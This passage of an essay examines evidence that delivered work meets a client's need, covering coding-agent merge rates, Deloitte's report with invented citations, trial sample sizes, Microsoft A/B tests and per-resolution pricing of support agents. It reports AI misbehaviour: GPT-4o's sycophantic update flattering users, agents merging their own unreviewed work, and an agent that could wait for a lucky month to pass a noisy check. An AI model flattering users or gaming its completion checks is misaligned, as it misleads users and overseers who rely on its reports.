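| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 87.1% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | 43.3% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 91.5% |

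The 44% may include changes that someone read carefully, because a developer who asks an agent for a change, reviews it and merges it under her own name counts as its author rather than its reviewer. The sample is also small when divided among six agents, and it excludes private projects.

A merge rate is a poor measure of whether work is acceptable. Projects merged 91.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, which looks far better than the result METR's maintainers gave any model. But only a third of Claude Code's merged changes in the sample had a separate human reviewer, and Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate reflects agents merging their own work. A merge of that kind is formally an acceptance, but it provides little evidence that the work is acceptable.

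Some clients later find that AI work needs more attention. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers reported that clients had asked them to fix or finish something an AI had produced. The figure doesn't separate clients who thought the work was finished from those who had always planned to use AI for a first draft and pay a person to finish it.

### Deloitte's refund

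A client can also accept faulty work after paying a reputable firm to take responsibility for it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to report on the computer system the department uses to penalise people on welfare. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

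Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. The corrected version, published that October, disclosed that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, though language models are well known to invent references.

Checking whether a cited work exists is a very easy kind of verification. A librarian could have done it in a day or two, and a program could have flagged the references that appear in no catalogue. The department evidently accepted the report without an effective check, so a grader would have done better than the people did. Human acceptance can add something that tests leave out, but only if the human looks at the work, and it doesn't replace the tests.

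The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is wrong. But a reader who can't check a recommendation directly has to rely on the evidence cited for it, and some of that evidence had never existed. Genuine references would have corrected the footnotes, but they would not have shown whether the department should follow the advice.

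## What is learned only after delivery

A client who checks every footnote before accepting a report still hasn't seen what happens when somebody follows its advice. The most direct evidence is an outcome measure, because it records the effect the client wanted and not just a property of the work. The clinic's outcome measure is the number of missed appointments, which the receptionists already record, although one month's count is less informative than it looks.

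### How many appointments the clinic has to count

Suppose the manager texts a randomly chosen half of the patients, leaves the other half without texts, and compares the two groups. She expects 12% of appointments to be missed without texts (p₁ = 0.12) and hopes for 9% with them (p₂ = 0.09). She wants only a 5% risk of finding a difference if the texts do nothing. She also wants an 80% chance, called the power of the trial, of detecting a fall to 9% if it is real. A standard formula gives the number of appointments she needs in each group:

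n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain 0.1056 + 0.0819 = 0.1875, which reflects how much the counts vary by chance. So n is 7.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0009, or about 1,630. The two groups together need about 3,260 appointments, which takes the clinic over three months.

If an agent finishes the service on 1 March, the manager won't have her answer until the second week of June. If the result is disappointing and she orders a change, testing the new version will take another three months. Counting missed appointments for three versions would take about ten months, even if the agent wrote each in a day. An agent can run automated tests hundreds of times in an afternoon and correct its code after each run, but it can't use the count of missed appointments this way.

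Stopping after one month would leave 500 appointments in each group and reduce the power to about 34%. The trial would then probably miss a real fall to 9%. Smaller effects take much longer to detect, because the difference in the formula is squared. Detecting a fall from 12% to 11% takes about 16,000 appointments per group, or nearly three years. (The formula also assumes that appointments are independent. Some patients have several, so the manager would need somewhat more.)

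Even a successful trial may not show whether the service meets her target. If the two groups miss 12% and 9%, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points. She can be fairly sure that the texts help, but not that they reduce misses by the three points she wanted.

The monthly count of missed appointments is also a poor completion condition because it varies by chance. If the task ends after any month with no more than 90 missed appointments out of 1,000, chance alone could end it.

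| True rate of missed appointments | Chance that a given month passes | Chance that at least one month in a year passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, so the service has no effect | Under 1% | About 2% |
| 10% | 16% | 87% |
| 9%, as the manager wanted | 53% | Over 99% |

A service that exactly meets her target fails in nearly half of all months, while one that only gets the rate down to 10% will probably pass within a year if the agent can wait for a lucky month. She can avoid this by fixing the length of the trial in advance and checking the result once, long after the agent has stopped work.

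Texting everybody and comparing this quarter with the last would be simpler, but the result could be misleading. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-week trial on a property website in which a new version did about 2% better on clicks than the old version in each week. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first gave an apparent advantage of 11.38%, nearly all of it due to other differences between the weeks. A flu outbreak or a bus strike could distort the clinic's count in the same way.

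### Product ideas at Microsoft

Large websites can run these trials much faster because they have many visitors. In an A/B test, a program randomly assigns each visitor to the current version of a page or a changed one, and the company compares what the two groups do. Kohavi and colleagues found that in well-run experiments at Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve. About a third made no significant difference, and about a third made things worse.

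Each of these ideas had seemed useful to the team that built it, but about two thirds did not meet the need by the measure that team had chosen. Nothing suggests that faulty code was usually the reason.

People at Microsoft were also bad at telling which ideas would work. Kohavi's team described eight past experiments and asked colleagues whether version A had won, version B had won or there was no significant difference. They offered a polo shirt for six correct answers, but none of the more than 200 participants won one. The average was 2.3 correct answers, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing. This is a reason to doubt that a client can predict a product's effect by inspecting it at delivery, though it doesn't show that product judgement is worthless, because the team probably chose experiments with surprising results.

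The "one third" figure is less solid than its frequent repetition suggests. Kohavi and colleagues don't say how many experiments it rests on. Their shared platform had run 54 in three years, though the search division ran many more on its own system. Teams also tend to test the ideas they are least sure about, which would lower the measured success rate. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that fewer than half of new features succeeded at Amazon, where testing every new feature was common practice. Some of the "flat" results may also have been real improvements too small to detect.

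Later figures are mostly lower. Bing (2013) reported that less than a third of ideas moved their intended measure, and that the share was lower still for Bing itself, Microsoft's search engine. The newsletter Product Growth, drawing on Kohavi's work, gives 10–15% for Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix and Bing, and 8% for a team at Airbnb that worked on the relevance of search results. These companies had already made many of the easy improvements, so a low rate doesn't mean their developers were worse. The figures are the firms' own or second-hand, and may be based on different definitions of success. They concern changes to heavily used websites, while the clinic has no reminders yet and may have more to gain.

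When few ideas work, a larger share of the apparent successes are due to chance. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the good ones. At the 5% level, about 45 of the useless ones will differ from the old version by chance, and about 22 of those will look better. More than a fifth of the 102 apparent successes are therefore false. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* similarly estimates that 5,000 experiments a year will produce hundreds of false positives.

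The choice of measure matters as much as the statistics. The team behind Microsoft's MSN home page considered adding three advertising offers, which its marketers expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. The team tested the change on 5% of American visitors for 12 days and counted clicks and page views as well as advertising revenue. Clicks and page views both fell by 0.35%. The team calculated that the lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, and dropped the idea. If they had measured only advertising revenue, they would presumably have judged the change a success.

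Another experiment tailored the list of common problems on Microsoft's support site to each visitor's browser and operating system. Clicks on the list rose by more than 50%, which the paper presents as proof that personalisation is valuable. Personalisation may well be valuable, but a visitor who clicks on an answer has not necessarily solved her problem. In *A Dirty Dozen*, also from Microsoft, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) call finding the right measures a key challenge, and warn that good measures are not enough because people misinterpret them.

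### Repairs and enhancements

Without an experiment, a company may take a long time to notice that a change has failed. When Microsoft's Office Online replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, it lost more than 80% of its responses. Microsoft took eight months to detect the loss, analyse it and replace the new version. Before the web, companies depended even more on users to tell them what was missing.

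Lientz and Swanson published a survey in 1978 that gives some idea of how much work this created. They asked 487 business data-processing installations how they divided their effort. Boehm reported in his 1979 survey of the field that maintenance took 49% of all software effort and development 43%.

| Part of the maintenance effort | Share |
|---|---|
| Enhancements for users | 41.8% |
| Emergency fixes and routine debugging | 21.7% |
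| Adapting to changes in input data and files | 17.4% |
| Everything else | 19.1% |

The installations spent about a fifth of all software effort (0.49 × 41.8%) on enhancements for users, almost twice what they spent on repairing faults. These figures suggest that departures from the program's specification made up less than half of what people learned after delivery.

They don't show that the original specifications were wrong, though. A user may ask for a new report because the designers misunderstood her job, because the job has changed, or because the program works so well that she has thought of another use for it. The survey counts all three as enhancements. It describes business computing in the 1970s, so the exact proportions are of historical interest.

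### Customer service sold by the resolved case

Some companies that sell AI agents for answering customers' questions already make evidence from use a completion condition. They charge only for the cases an agent resolves. In April 2026, HubSpot, which makes sales and customer service software, switched from charging $1 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for each resolved case.

Whether that is true depends on the definition of "resolved". Intercom's AI agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per resolution. A resolution counts as "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the last answer was satisfactory, for example by typing "OK thanks". It counts as "assumed" if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance", and 24 hours of silence are enough. The table combines Fin's pricing page with a longer list of cases from Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, which applies to clients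 who use Fin inside Intercom.

| After Fin's answer, the customer ... | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| Says that it helped | Yes |
| Leaves without replying | Yes |
| Is frustrated and leaves | Yes, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case to a person |
| Hears from a member of staff without having asked for one | Yes |
| Asks for a person, but gives up when the system asks for more information | Yes, if the client has turned on the setting that collects it |
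| Asks a follow-up question, and a person takes over | No |
| Returns later to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes the charge |

The fifth row is hard to reconcile with the same page's promise that clients never pay if a customer explicitly asks for a human. But Intercom is fairly open about the rest. It directly answers the question about frustrated customers and suggests ways to hand them over to a human sooner. It also doesn't charge if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies.

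Suppose the clinic puts such an agent on its website, and two patients ask how to move their Thursday appointments. The agent tells both to phone between nine and five, and both close the chat window. One phones and gets a new appointment. The other can't make private calls at work, gives up and misses her appointment. The two conversations look identical, so after 24 hours both count as resolutions and the clinic owes $1.98.

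The definition does capture something the clinic needs. Neither patient asked a receptionist for further help in the chat, so the agent probably saved the receptionists some time. But the definition doesn't capture whether the patients got what they came for. Sellers can reasonably argue that most people whose problem is solved don't write back to say so, and that counting only confirmed cases would leave out much of the agent's good work. But a patient's silence is still ambiguous, as a client's is during an acceptance period.

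Other sellers define a resolved conversation differently. HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved if its agent has shared a source or performed an action, such as resetting a password, and no qualifying handoff to a person follows within 72 hours of the visitor's last message. After that, even negative feedback doesn't change the status, according to HubSpot documentation quoted in *HubSpot Breeze Pricing Change* (2026) by Resolve247, which sells a competing product. If the visitor comes back after the 72 hours, HubSpot can charge a second time.

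Under rules Zendesk introduced in May 2026, a language model also checks the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up. If the model classifies the request as satisfactorily resolved by the agent, the case becomes a "verified resolution" and counts against the client's allowance. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution" and costs nothing. Atlassian also uses a language model to judge resolutions, and requires a complete answer with no handoff, according to its *About customer service agent resolutions*.

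A model that reads the conversation can catch an irrelevant or incomplete answer, which is a real improvement on a timer. It can't tell the clinic's two patients apart, however capable it is, because they parted ways after the conversation ended. (Zendesk's "verified" is also not verification in Boehm's sense unless the request itself counts as the specification.)

TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reports Zendesk's statement that its own dedicated AI model would "independently" verify each resolution. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls it a conflict of interest for a seller's AI to grade its own work, especially when the grade determines the bill. The criticism is fair, although Fin is a competitor that offers its own AI-based quality score and bills when a customer stops replying.

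The published resolution rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. HubSpot claims that its agent resolves 65% of conversations, but HubSpot itself defines what counts as resolved. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate on its clients' dashboards now includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If 300 of a client's 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and 200 are contained ones, this change raises the reported rate from 30% to 50%, though the agent has not improved.

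There is little independent evidence on how many of these cases are really solved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, one client (bosbeest, 2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but the client thought Fin had not solved 9 of those at all. That leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.) One dissatisfied client's review of 16 cases can't establish a general error rate, but it does show that a reported resolution rate can be more than twice the client's own estimate.

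A buyer could get much better evidence for little money. Intercom reports assumed and confirmed resolutions separately, so the clinic could phone 50 patients from the assumed group a week later. It could also send a random tenth of enquiries straight to a receptionist and compare how many patients in each group keep or move their appointments. Either check would come closer to measuring outcomes than anything in the conversation does.

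### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI measured what users thought of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, while they were using it, but the results misled the company, which later withdrew the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the evidence the company had before release.

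| Evidence | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on prepared sets of tasks | Generally good | No evaluation for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

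OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' vague unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

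This was partly a failure of verification. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The new model therefore departed from its specification, and nobody had included a test that would have detected this before release.

The A/B test is more troubling because real users tried the product in its real setting, as they should in a good validation trial. But its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. A person who gets flattering advice about a bad business plan may well give it a thumbs-up, and won't find out that the advice was bad until she has spent her savings. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

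The test was also less independent of the training than it may have seemed. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which made the model more likely to give answers that users would rate highly. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings then helped to decide whether the result was good, so any flattery they had encouraged in training would tend to pass the test. Tests written by the same model as the code have a similar weakness.

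The testers' unease about the update was harder to judge before release. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and if they felt uneasy before every release, their unease was weak evidence. Still, the testers had disagreed with the ratings about something the ratings were poorly suited to measure. OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days and had people read a sample of the highly rated conversations. It has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

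The clinic can check its own measure more easily. If the manager also counts kept appointments, she will notice when missed appointments fall only because an agent has made booking awkward. The second count takes almost no extra work and is closer to what she wants, which is for patients to see a doctor. It still doesn't show whether seeing the doctor helped them.
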